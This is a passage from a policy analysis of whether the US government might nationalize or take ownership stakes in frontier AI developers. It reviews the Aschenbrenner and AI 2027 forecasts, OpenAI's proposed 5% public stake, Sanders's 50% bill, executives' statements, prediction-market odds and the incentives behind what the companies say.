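| Kokotajlo and colleagues | The cabinet considers nationalization and decides against it | February 2027 | Trump considered public stakes in AI companies in June 2026, which wouldn't give the government control | Not yet due |
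| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Officials join the leading developer's management | October 2027 | The September pact required board committees but no officials on them | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | The president uses the DPA to combine AGI projects | November 2027, in one ending | Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, for another purpose | Not yet due |

The only prediction that fully came true was the easiest, since the Pentagon buys software from many companies. The break-in at Hugging Face only partly fits Aschenbrenner's description, because an AI company's systems are not critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. The predictions that would amount to a takeover are all for 2027 or 2028. Others who graded Aschenbrenner's series reached a similar conclusion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* noted that the national security agencies were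 becoming more involved but that there was no government project yet, and left the prediction open. *How did Leopold do* considered his AI revenue forecast his clearest miss. He had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest estimate that spring was $60 billion.

### Why the events of 2026 are only partial support

Hegseth threatened to use the DPA 21 months before the fictional president uses it in *AI 2027*, but for a different purpose. He wanted looser terms on a finished model from a company that had refused them, whereas the president uses the law to concentrate computing power in one AGI project, with the companies' agreement. Carrying out Hegseth's threat would not have begun such a takeover, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have been training separate models.

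The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June is further from Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected the government to take charge because it wanted to build superintelligence before China did. The Commerce Department only restricted finished models and didn't try to merge the companies.

Both episodes support one of his premises, that officials will use national security powers against an AI company quickly and without waiting for Congress. Sceptics could reasonably have doubted this in 2024. But a government that only wanted to be a demanding customer or a strict regulator might have acted the same way, so the episodes are only modest evidence of a coming national project. A large appropriation for a government-run training cluster would be much better evidence, as would official pressure on rival developers to pool their computing power. The voluntary commitments the White House obtained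 in the autumn include neither.

Aschenbrenner's phrase "some form of government AGI project" is broad enough that a sympathetic reader could count a large defence contract in 2028 as fulfilling his prediction. A fair test would be whether officials, rather than the companies, were deciding what to train.

### Later revisions

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have revised their estimates of AI progress several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that the measurable quantities in their scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed during 2025. Progress then accelerated. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software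 engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August, their timelines had shortened slightly again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

These revisions are about what AI can do, but they also affect when a government takeover might happen. In the scenario, superhuman coding arrives in March 2027 and the DPA takeover follows eight months later. With the same gap, an automated coder in mid-2028 would put the takeover in early 2029. Stretching the original timetable to match the 65% pace gives spring 2029. Both calculations are rough, and neither is the authors' own forecast. Progress since April suggests the date could be earlier. A new president takes office in January 2029, so a delay of a few months could change who makes the decision.

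Kokotajlo followed his earlier forecast of what governments would do with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he told Lawfare was "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". He said it assumes the government follows his group's advice.

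## Do executives expect the government to own part of their companies?

Since early 2025, Sam Altman has been trying to interest the Trump administration in owning a small share of OpenAI. No other frontier developer has publicly offered the government a share, and most of those that have commented say they aren't discussing it. Altman's offer suggests he wants the government to own part of OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of whether he expects the government to accept.

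Owning part of a company is different from controlling it. Shareholders receive a portion of whatever the company pays out and profit if the share price rises. They also vote, usually with one vote per share, and whoever holds most of the votes can appoint the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. The other shareholders could together outvote a government with 5% of the votes, but a government with more than half could choose the board, which would be nationalization.

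Companies can also separate control from ownership. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a 27% stake (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The nonprofit OpenAI foundation kept 26% but has legal control. The US government used the same technique when it approved US Steel's merger with Nippon Steel. In return, it got a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). A golden share that covered training runs would give officials far more power over AGI than a tenth of OpenAI's ordinary stock.

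### November 2025: loan guarantees and public data centres

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the US government could help attract investment in AI infrastructure by guaranteeing loans to build it. Taxpayers would then repay the lenders if the borrower couldn't. OpenAI expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion that year and was looking at spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, so lenders might want a guarantee. After fierce criticism Friar withdrew the remark, saying she had explained herself clumsily.

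Altman replied on X the day after the conference. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centres," he wrote, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. He said that governments shouldn't pick winners and that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix. But he thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure themselves, as long as they also kept the profits. He suggested a "strategic national reserve of computing power".

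A loan guarantee would expose the public to the risk without giving it any ownership. With a public data centre, the government would own the machines but not the company that trains models on them. Neither is a takeover, but the data centre matters more for AGI because a government with enough computing power could train its own models or decide which developers could use its machines. Altman presented the reserve of computing power as a response to a shortage, not as a step towards the government AGI project he has said he would prefer in principle.

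By then he had suggested a government shareholding to Trump, according to a report by the news outlet NOTUS that Ma summarises. This seems to conflict with his statement that governments shouldn't pick winners. He could answer that the government wouldn't be picking winners if every leading developer gave it the same percentage stake, as OpenAI later proposed.

### April 2026: a public wealth fund

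OpenAI published its policy paper on superintelligence on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The paper proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a direct share in the growth AI produces. AI companies would provide some of the money, and the fund could invest in diversified long-term assets, according to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima.

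A fund like that might have no influence over OpenAI. If developers paid in cash and the fund invested it broadly, the government would own very little of any one AI company. It would get votes only if developers paid in their own voting shares. The paper also leaves open the possibility of taxing automated labour, or of shifting taxes from wages to capital gains and corporate income, which would raise money without public ownership.

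On the web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company asked for comments, received more than 400, and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work that builds on the ideas. OpenAI therefore favored the proposed fund only tentatively, and the paper is poor evidence that the company expected Washington to create one.

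### Sanders's 50% and Sacks's objection

On 1 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Altman asked to see him that week, and they talked for nearly an hour. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman also wanted the public to hold equity but couldn't support 50%. Sanders wanted half so that the public would have a say in the companies' decisions.

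Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use the votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The government would also get seats on company boards, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). The researchers warned that the measure could face constitutional challenges.

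The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centre operators and makers of advanced robots. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the two could not share directors. Google and Meta would each have to split in two before the state took its half of the AI business.

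Bernie Sanders's bill comes closest to nationalization of the proposals in Congress in 2026. But Bruce Schneier, who wants the state to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, thinks it wouldn't give the government control. He said that under the bill "control will be maintained by the tech oligarchs" and the government would only gain a conflict of interest as their regulator (quoted in Boulard, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*). Schneier probably underestimates how much influence half the votes and some board seats would give the government, though he would be right if a commission rarely used them.

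The bill's two aims also conflict. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 per American. But AI developers mostly spend their profits. In Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says he doesn't expect them to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". The commission could raise cash by selling shares, but it would lose the votes that come with them.

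Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January, and a reintroduced version would face the same risk of a veto as the SAFE AI Act. But Trump likes government shareholdings, though Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes this to an interest in profit.

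David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to Sanders's plan on 5 June. He joked that the industry's leaders had almost earned it by frightening people, but warned that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He feared that a government that owned the leading AI would use it to monitor people, enforce political conformity and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour, so that America could beat China and still end up with "a CCP-style social credit system".

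This is a serious objection to state control, and it resembles Dario Amodei's worry about unaccountable governments. It is a weaker objection to a small shareholding, because a government with 5% of OpenAI couldn't order it to rewrite history. A government also doesn't need shares to misuse AI. The Pentagon demanded looser limits on Claude without owning any of Anthropic, and laws against mass surveillance would address Sacks's fear more directly than barring the government from owning shares. Sacks has a stronger argument about fusion, since even a small stake gives officials and executives a shared interest in OpenAI's share price.

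### July 2026: the 5% proposal

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The report cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, which it called conceptual and early-stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5% government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The other leading US developers would each contribute 5% too.

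Neither OpenAI nor the White House confirmed these terms on the record, and the voting rights were unsettled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). There is better evidence for the general idea of a public stake than for the 5% figure, because OpenAI had published its plan for a fund and Trump had told reporters in June that a public stake in AI companies "could be a beautiful thing".

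The fund that was supposed to receive the shares did not exist. Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for a sovereign wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that an executive order can't create one. Semafor reported that officials dropped the idea later that year because of concerns about the national debt. The government got its Intel shares under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but a deal with AI developers would probably need a new law.

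Trump's advisers also disagreed about where any shares should go. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. The choice affects who would control the votes attached to the shares. Officials could tell a sovereign wealth fund to cast them all the same way. If the shares belonged to millions of families, the government would have a much harder time using them to steer OpenAI.

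The timing raised suspicion because OpenAI had just limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the White House was still deciding when the company could offer the models widely. The *FT* (2026) wrote that OpenAI was seeking "to clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in" from the administration. Axios noted that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to hold back the company's models. Altman's stated reason was that a public shareholding is the best way to share the gains from AI.

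Investors told Axios that the proposal looked like a publicity stunt. The amounts per person would be small. Split among about 340 million Americans, 5% of OpenAI would have been worth about $125 per person. If the fund paid out 5% a year, the rate Sanders has in mind, each person would get about $6. Contributions from Google and Meta would raise that figure, but neither company had agreed to contribute.

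No agreement appears to have followed by early December 2026. Congress would probably have had to act, so the lack of an agreement doesn't show that the offer was insincere. But one AI lobbyist told Semafor that even the companies that had "paid lip service" to the idea were unlikely to make a real effort.

### What 5% and 50% would mean at OpenAI

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. The table assumes that OpenAI pays by issuing new shares to the government, that each share has one vote, and that the company's total value doesn't change.

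| | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Share of votes | 5% | 50% |
| Power to block a majority decision | Only with allies | Yes |
| Power to appoint the board | No | Only if at least one other shareholder agrees or doesn't vote |
| OpenAI foundation's 26% shrinks to | 24.7% | 13% |
| Microsoft's 27% shrinks to | 25.7% | 13.5% |

A shareholder with exactly half the votes would tie if everyone else voted the other way. But some shareholders of a large public company never vote, so half would usually be enough to win.

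OpenAI doesn't fit this model, because its foundation has legal control with barely a quarter of the shares. A 5% holder would have even less influence than its votes suggest. A 50% holder might not be able to choose the board, unless the law that created the stake also overrode the foundation's special rights. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* says the commission in Sanders's bill would exercise "all voting and governance rights attached to the equity interests", so the commission's power would depend largely on which rights came with the shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a similar obstacle to government control.

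A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion in July. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that the company sought in its October filing, the same stake would be worth $70 billion. At the July valuations, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would have supplied only about an eighth of Sanders's $7 trillion fund, so most of it would have to come from other companies.

### How the other companies responded

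Trump said on 5 June that AI executives would soon come to the White House to discuss a partnership with the public, and that he had "spoken to all of them" about it. This surprised some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Four people told the paper that certain companies had not been part of any such conversation, and one guessed that Trump had talked to a single executive and exaggerated. Several suspected that he had talked to Altman. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one of them said. These remarks are anonymous and some come from OpenAI's competitors, but the suspicion is understandable after the episode over loan guarantees.

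- **Anthropic** had not discussed a government stake, according to unnamed sources in both June and July. The company itself declined to comment in July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* points out. It has, however, supported giving people "pre-distributive capital accounts", which could hold shares in AI companies.
- **Meta** was mostly uninterested. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that a government stake was not something "we've spent a ton of time on", in Politico's *Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI* (2026). He thought companies should put their money into infrastructure and the communities around it.
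- **Microsoft** executives were also cool towards the idea, Semafor reported.
- **xAI** declined to comment to the Washington Examiner.
- **Nvidia**, which makes the chips, had not had "a dialogue" with the White House about it, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

None of these companies predicted whether the government would become a shareholder. The Next Web reports, however, that Alex Karp of Palantir expects full nationalization of the frontier developers whether OpenAI's plan or Sanders's wins. That would be a forecast, unlike his conditional warning in March. But The Next Web was paraphrasing him, and headline writers had already dropped his conditions once.

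Outsiders can learn more from the administration's record than from the companies' silence. By July 2026 it had taken shares in Intel, mining companies and nine developers of quantum computers. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* reports that a 15% holding made the Defense Department the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which operates the only rare earth mine in the United States. So it is quite plausible that the government would take shares in an AI developer. But it usually got its shares in return for public money, which companies valued as highly as OpenAI and Anthropic need much less.

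### Would a voluntary stake make a takeover likelier?

A voluntary stake could make a takeover easier, because Congress would already have authorised public ownership of AI companies and a fund would exist to hold the shares. A later Congress that wanted 30% could amend that law instead of passing a new one. Universal Asset Owners' *When the state joins the cap table* also raises the possibility that a later president might treat the shares as a strategic asset. A stake is not entirely voluntary if the government has just delayed the company's products. Semafor suggested that the June export controls on Anthropic could become a "stepping stone" to public ownership if Trump chose to apply pressure.

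A financial crisis could turn a small government stake into a large one, because a rescue could give the government new shares and much more control. Quartz describes a senator's concern that a government with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would want to rescue them if they got into trouble, and would be lenient on safety rules in the meantime. The Trump administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines in 2026 when it was failing, but couldn't reach a deal, and Spirit closed.

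The opposite argument is that giving the government a 5% stake would protect AI companies from having to give up 50%. The Next Web interprets OpenAI's offer as a hedge against something much larger. If voters already received a dividend from AI companies, Sanders would find it harder to persuade them that they were getting nothing. The government would also lose money whenever it damaged a company it partly owned. Intel's case modestly supports this view, because the government's 9.9% stake had not led to a takeover by July, and the shares had risen nearly 400%. But Intel was struggling when the government invested, and nobody was urging the state to seize it for fear of what its products might do.

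The protective argument is stronger when the pressure for a takeover comes from anger about wealth, and weak when it comes from concern about national security. The government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 concerned military use and cyberattacks, and a president who believed that a model could disable the power grid would be unlikely to hold back from a takeover to protect a $42.6 billion investment. That president wouldn't need the shares either, since the government could use emergency powers or ask Congress for new powers. A donated 5% stake without votes would therefore probably have little effect on the odds of a takeover. A golden share with a veto over training, or a rescue paid for in voting stock, would raise them much more.

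## How have expectations shifted since 2023?

The heads of the frontier developers now describe the government's role in much more detail than they did in 2023, but none of them has started calling a takeover likely. Palantir's CEO, Alex Karp, has, but his company doesn't train frontier models.

The table shows what kind of statement each main speaker made and how much control it implied. The five degrees of control are disclosure, a power to block releases, compelled service, part ownership, and a state-run project or full ownership. A dash doesn't mean the speaker said nothing in those years.

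| Speaker | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Preference: a government project (fifth), and meanwhile licences (second). Forecast: the government won't do it competently soon | Preference: public data centres and a small government stake (fourth) | Preference: a government project (fifth) and a small stake (fourth). Forecast: nationalization isn't very likely |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Forecast: "substantial involvement" of governments by about 2028 (degree unclear). Preference: perhaps handing over the most dangerous components (partial takeover) | Preference: testing and help with security (first) | Preference: a power to block releases (second). Warning: tougher measures may become necessary |
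| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Preference: an international body like CERN and the IPCC (degree unclear) | – | Preference: a CERN for AI (possibly fifth), then a US standards body (first, later second) |
| Elon Musk, xAI | – | – | Preference: review by rival companies (first, with the second in reserve) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | – | – | Preference: early access for officials without a veto (first) |
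| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | – | – | Warning: politics won't tolerate a few dominant companies (degree unclear) |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | – | Forecast, made privately from about December: nationalization (fifth) | Warning in March, forecast in June: nationalization (fifth) |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly OpenAI | Forecast: a US project by 2027 or 2028 (fifth) | – | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | – | Forecast: officials help run the leading developer from October 2027 (soft nationalization) | Preference: a plan he recommends to governments (degree unclear) |

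### Likelihood, form and dates

Altman is the only head of a frontier developer in the table who discussed the odds of a government takeover in both 2023 and 2026, and his view hardly changed. Both times, he liked the idea of a government project but didn't expect one soon. Some coverage made him sound more alarmed. Futurism paraphrased his February answer as saying that the threat of nationalization was to be expected in the long term, then quoted him saying it didn't seem very likely.

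Karp became more definite between March and June 2026. In March he attached conditions to his prediction that the frontier developers would be nationalized. In early June he said on the technology show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" them. He said he had been calling other technology bosses and "telling them for six months we're going to be nationalized", according to Fortune (2026). He also scolded his peers for being too relaxed, so he presumably still hoped that they could prevent it.

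Executives' proposals have shifted toward national institutions. In 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested an authority like the IAEA, and Amodei spoke of an "assembly of government bodies". By the summer of 2026 Amodei wanted an American regulator modelled on the FAA, and Hassabis wanted an American standards body modelled on FINRA. The change is partial, since Hassabis hopes other countries will agree on shared standards later, and Altman's government project was always national. Since at least 2024, the researchers who forecast a takeover have expected the US government to lead it.

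Predictions still rarely include dates. Only the two researchers in the table gave a date for an actual takeover, and no executive did so in 2026, not even Karp.

### What outsiders forecast

Outside forecasters have given both probabilities and deadlines. Manifold users bet play money, while Metaculus pools forecasts without betting. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* defines control as "direct managerial authority" that must be dominant but needn't be complete, which is close to a takeover. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the whole industry. Octagon AI, which compares its own model's forecasts with market prices, tracks a nearly identical question with a deadline one year later.

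Other questions are about nationalization. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* reproduces a Manifold question, and Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates "soft" from "hard" nationalization.

| Event | Date of forecast | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | November 2024 | Manifold | 37% |
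| Same event | April 2025 | Manifold | 30% |
| Same event | 1 February 2026 | Manifold | 21% |
| US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | November 2025 | Metaculus | 20% |
| Nearly the same event, before 2030 | June 2026 | Octagon AI | 40% |
| A top US AI lab is nationalized by 2030 | February 2025 | Manifold | 42% |
| Same event | June 2026 | CoinRithm | 65% |
| Any AI company is nationalized by 2030 | January 2025 | Manifold | 78% soft, 45% hard |
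| Any frontier AI company is nationalized by 2030 | September 2025 | Manifold | 78% soft, 47% hard |

The OpenAI market jumped 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024. It then fell from 37% in November 2024 to 21% in February 2026. Some decline is normal as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. If traders had thought a takeover equally likely at any moment before 2030, the passage of time alone would have lowered the 37% to about 30%. The rest of the fall suggests that traders became more sceptical over those 15 months, while AI improved quickly and Trump returned to office.

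Estimates seem to have risen after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic. The market on nationalizing a top lab was at 65% in June 2026, up from 42% sixteen months earlier. The 40% that Octagon AI reported that month is also well above the earlier Metaculus forecast, which implies about 22% for the later deadline on the same assumption of constant risk. But these two numbers come from different groups of forecasters, who may have disagreed all along.

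The June figures also contradict each other. The chance of the government nationalizing a top AI lab stood at 65%, and the chance of it taking control of an AI company at 40%, but the first can't be more likely because nationalizing a lab is one way of taking control of a company. The 65% came from 39 people who weren't betting real money, so it deserves less weight than its precision suggests. The market on soft and hard nationalization had only seven traders in January 2025 and nine in September, so it unsurprisingly barely moved. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) had three forecasters in October 2025, who put soft nationalization of at least one frontier company at 75%.

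A workshop held before the 2026 clashes is more informative, because its participants considered what form government control would take. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to suppose that the first "AIR-10", their term for a very advanced AI system, is developed in the United States by 2035. The participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. Their estimates averaged 34%, with the experts at 40% and the forecasters at 28%.

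The 34% breaks down as follows:

- a government-led consortium, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a nationalized company, 4%
- legal compulsion of a private company, 3%

The group's estimate was 4% for nationalization and more than eight times as high for any government-led project. The participants were also very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. Altman's view that nationalization isn't very likely is consistent with all of the group's estimates.

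Outsiders may have been too cautious about the second degree of control. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that closed shortly before 12 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and only a 25% chance by 2028. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic its order. The order may not count as such a restriction, because it was a recall, but officials used much the same power years before most experts thought it likely.

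Outsiders became more sceptical until early 2026 and then probably less so. Karp also became less sceptical, but by his account he was already warning other executives when the OpenAI market was at 21%. As far as anyone can tell, Altman's estimate didn't change.

### The Atlantic on full nationalization

In April 2026 Wong and Shroff reported in The Atlantic's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* that the administration was looking at ways to exert more control over the leading developers. One person with knowledge of the discussions told them that officials had talked more about the DPA after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Over the previous year, several senators had proposed legislation that would direct federal agencies to explore "potential nationalization". Lawyers for the biggest AI companies were paying attention, though Wong and Shroff don't describe any specific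 preparations.

A single unnamed source is weak evidence of what the administration intended. Officials did act against Anthropic's newest models two months later, which fits the report, but they used export controls rather than the DPA.

Wong and Shroff thought full nationalization was "in all likelihood not going to happen", according to a summary by Claw Times. They were picturing top researchers working in secure Pentagon facilities and the military controlling the computing power. Their main reason was cost, since the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and the industry is worth trillions of dollars. They based their account on about a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars.

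This is a good argument against buying the companies, but a weaker one against running them for a while, because renting a company during an emergency costs much less than buying it. The article mentions that President Wilson took over the railways in the First World War, and that the government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship during the financial crisis. Wilson's government paid the railways' owners for the use of their property and returned the lines to private operation in 1920.

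The article considered milder forms of control more realistic. The government could regulate AI companies like electricity suppliers, capping their prices and requiring them to serve all customers. Altman has described a future where people buy intelligence "on a meter". Price caps wouldn't amount to a takeover. The government could also take shares in the companies or place its own people inside them. Claw Times calls this current policy and cites the appointment of Paul Nakasone, a retired director of the National Security Agency, to OpenAI's board. That overstates the government's role, since OpenAI made the appointment and Nakasone no longer works for the state.

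Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, told The Atlantic that "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative" if AI replaces much of the workforce and a handful of companies end up running most of the economy. Like Karp's prediction in March, his depends on jobs, but it also depends on an extreme concentration of economic power, which has not happened.

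### Four explanations

If more capable models explain the change, expectations should rise as AI improves, or at least jump after major releases. Adam Thierer describes such jumps in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that calls for extreme measures, including nationalization, followed the debut of ChatGPT, then subsided, and returned after Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. Thierer opposes every form of government ownership and didn't count the calls systematically, but the timing of other events supports his account. Amodei cited Mythos as a reason when he asked for binding regulation. The market that Octagon AI follows rose nine points on 18 April, in the month Anthropic announced the model, although other news may have moved it.

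Improvements in AI models explain less of the shift in expectations before April. Altman argued most firmly for a government project in the spring of 2023, when models were far weaker. He and Karp both discussed nationalization before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the OpenAI market fell while models were improving fast. A frightening demonstration seems to affect expectations more than steady progress does.

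If the new administration caused the change, it should have begun around January 2025. The talk of government shareholdings fits that timing well. Altman began trying to interest Trump's officials in a stake early that year, and the administration later bought shares in other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Trump also told defence contractors to stop buying back their shares and to limit their chief executives' pay. A company that saw this could reasonably expect him to interfere in AI too.

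But forecasters didn't become more worried about a takeover during his first year back in office, and Aschenbrenner had made his prediction before the election. The administration hasn't moved steadily towards control either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says it has "veered wildly" from a hands-off policy to the June order and back. In August officials called in the largest developers and told them that the government would review new models. A month later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out slowing AI development, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The new administration explains the interest in shares better than it explains anything else in the table.

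As one would expect, there was a clear burst of statements after 24 February 2026, when Hegseth threatened Anthropic. Altman took questions on nationalization within days, and Karp gave his warning in early March. Futurism reports that Kevin Roose, a host of the podcast Hard Fork, wondered whether the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalizing the industry. It is harder to tell whether the order of 12 June prompted the proposals made around then. Hassabis and Musk made theirs in July, but Amodei had published his days before the order.

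Private expectations of a takeover predate the clashes. Karp says he began his calls around December 2025, although "six months" may be a loose estimate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including executives at leading AI companies, reported that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the Anthropic dispute made public a question that had mostly been confined to AI safety researchers and classified policy discussions. The clashes therefore better explain why so many people spoke up in 2026 than why Karp or Aschenbrenner expected a takeover. They probably changed outsiders' estimates, but the market readings are too far apart to separate the effect of the Pentagon dispute from that of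 Mythos.

The last possibility is that executives held the same views all along and interviewers began to ask about them. If so, most of the statements should be answers to questions, and a speaker's later answers should resemble the earlier ones. Altman's statements fit this closely. He made his February remark while answering users on X, and he said that a fear of nationalization seemed to be "behind a lot of the questions", according to Slashdot. One user asked OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan whether the company's contracts would require it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. She said no, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys.

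Most of the other statements weren't prompted by interviewers. Karp brought up nationalization unasked at the a16z conference, and Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg set out their 2026 proposals in their own essays. Interviewers were also asking about the subject before 2026. Dwarkesh Patel and Ezra Klein pressed Amodei on it in 2023 and 2024.

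## What incentives shape these statements?

Several executives brought up government control unprompted in 2026, and their companies had something to gain or lose by it. This affects how much an outsider can learn from the statements, even if they are sincere. A remark that hurts the speaker's company is better evidence of what the speaker believes than one that helps it, because the speaker might have made the helpful remark without believing it. American courts apply the same reasoning when they allow some second-hand testimony because the original speaker was admitting something damaging.

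One way to account for these incentives is to ask what a leader would say if only one of them mattered, and then look for statements that don't fit. But every leader has several incentives at once, and a remark that loses the company a contract may also appeal to engineers.

### Contracts and public money

A leader who wants government contracts has an incentive to praise partnership, defer to elected officials and avoid suggesting that those officials might seize anything. Much of what Sam Altman said in 2026 fits this incentive. He called for "close partnership" the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, and in September he described the government's review of Astra as productive. He had good commercial reasons to say both, even if he privately expected a takeover. But he also called the designation of Anthropic a very bad decision and admitted he was worried that OpenAI might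 one day get the same label. Admitting fear of a new customer goes against the incentive, but only mildly, because OpenAI was facing a user backlash at the time.

Dario Amodei's statements fit Anthropic's incentives much worse. In January 2026, while Anthropic was selling Claude to the Pentagon, he published an essay that ranked democracies with advanced AI as a greater danger than AI companies. A month later he refused the Pentagon's new terms. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic had kept the same two limits since it entered the defence market, so it didn't invent them for the dispute. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and Hegseth was boasting that he had kicked the company out "forever", according to Roytburg.

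*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on the company's S-1, the document it had to file before selling shares. In it, Anthropic told investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also said it expected to keep speaking out. Amodei therefore risks harming his company when he voices distrust of unchecked government power. His willingness to do so is good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence about what he expects the government to do.

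A leader who hopes for public money has an incentive to say that AI is too important and too expensive to leave to private investors. Ideally for that leader, the state would pay and the company would stay in charge. OpenAI's proposals fit this closely, including public data centres, energy partnerships and the 5% stake. Altman's insistence in November 2025 that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix doesn't fit, but he said that while trying to calm the anger over loan guarantees.

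His view that AGI should ideally be a government project is harder to classify. It goes further than he needs to go to raise money, since a real government project might leave OpenAI's investors with nothing. But saying so carries little risk for him, because he has always added that he doesn't expect such a project soon.

Anthropic has less need of public money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so its lack of interest in a government stake is unsurprising. That could change, because it has also committed to buying computing power for what Mowshowitz estimates is roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash.

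### Regulation, antitrust and rivals

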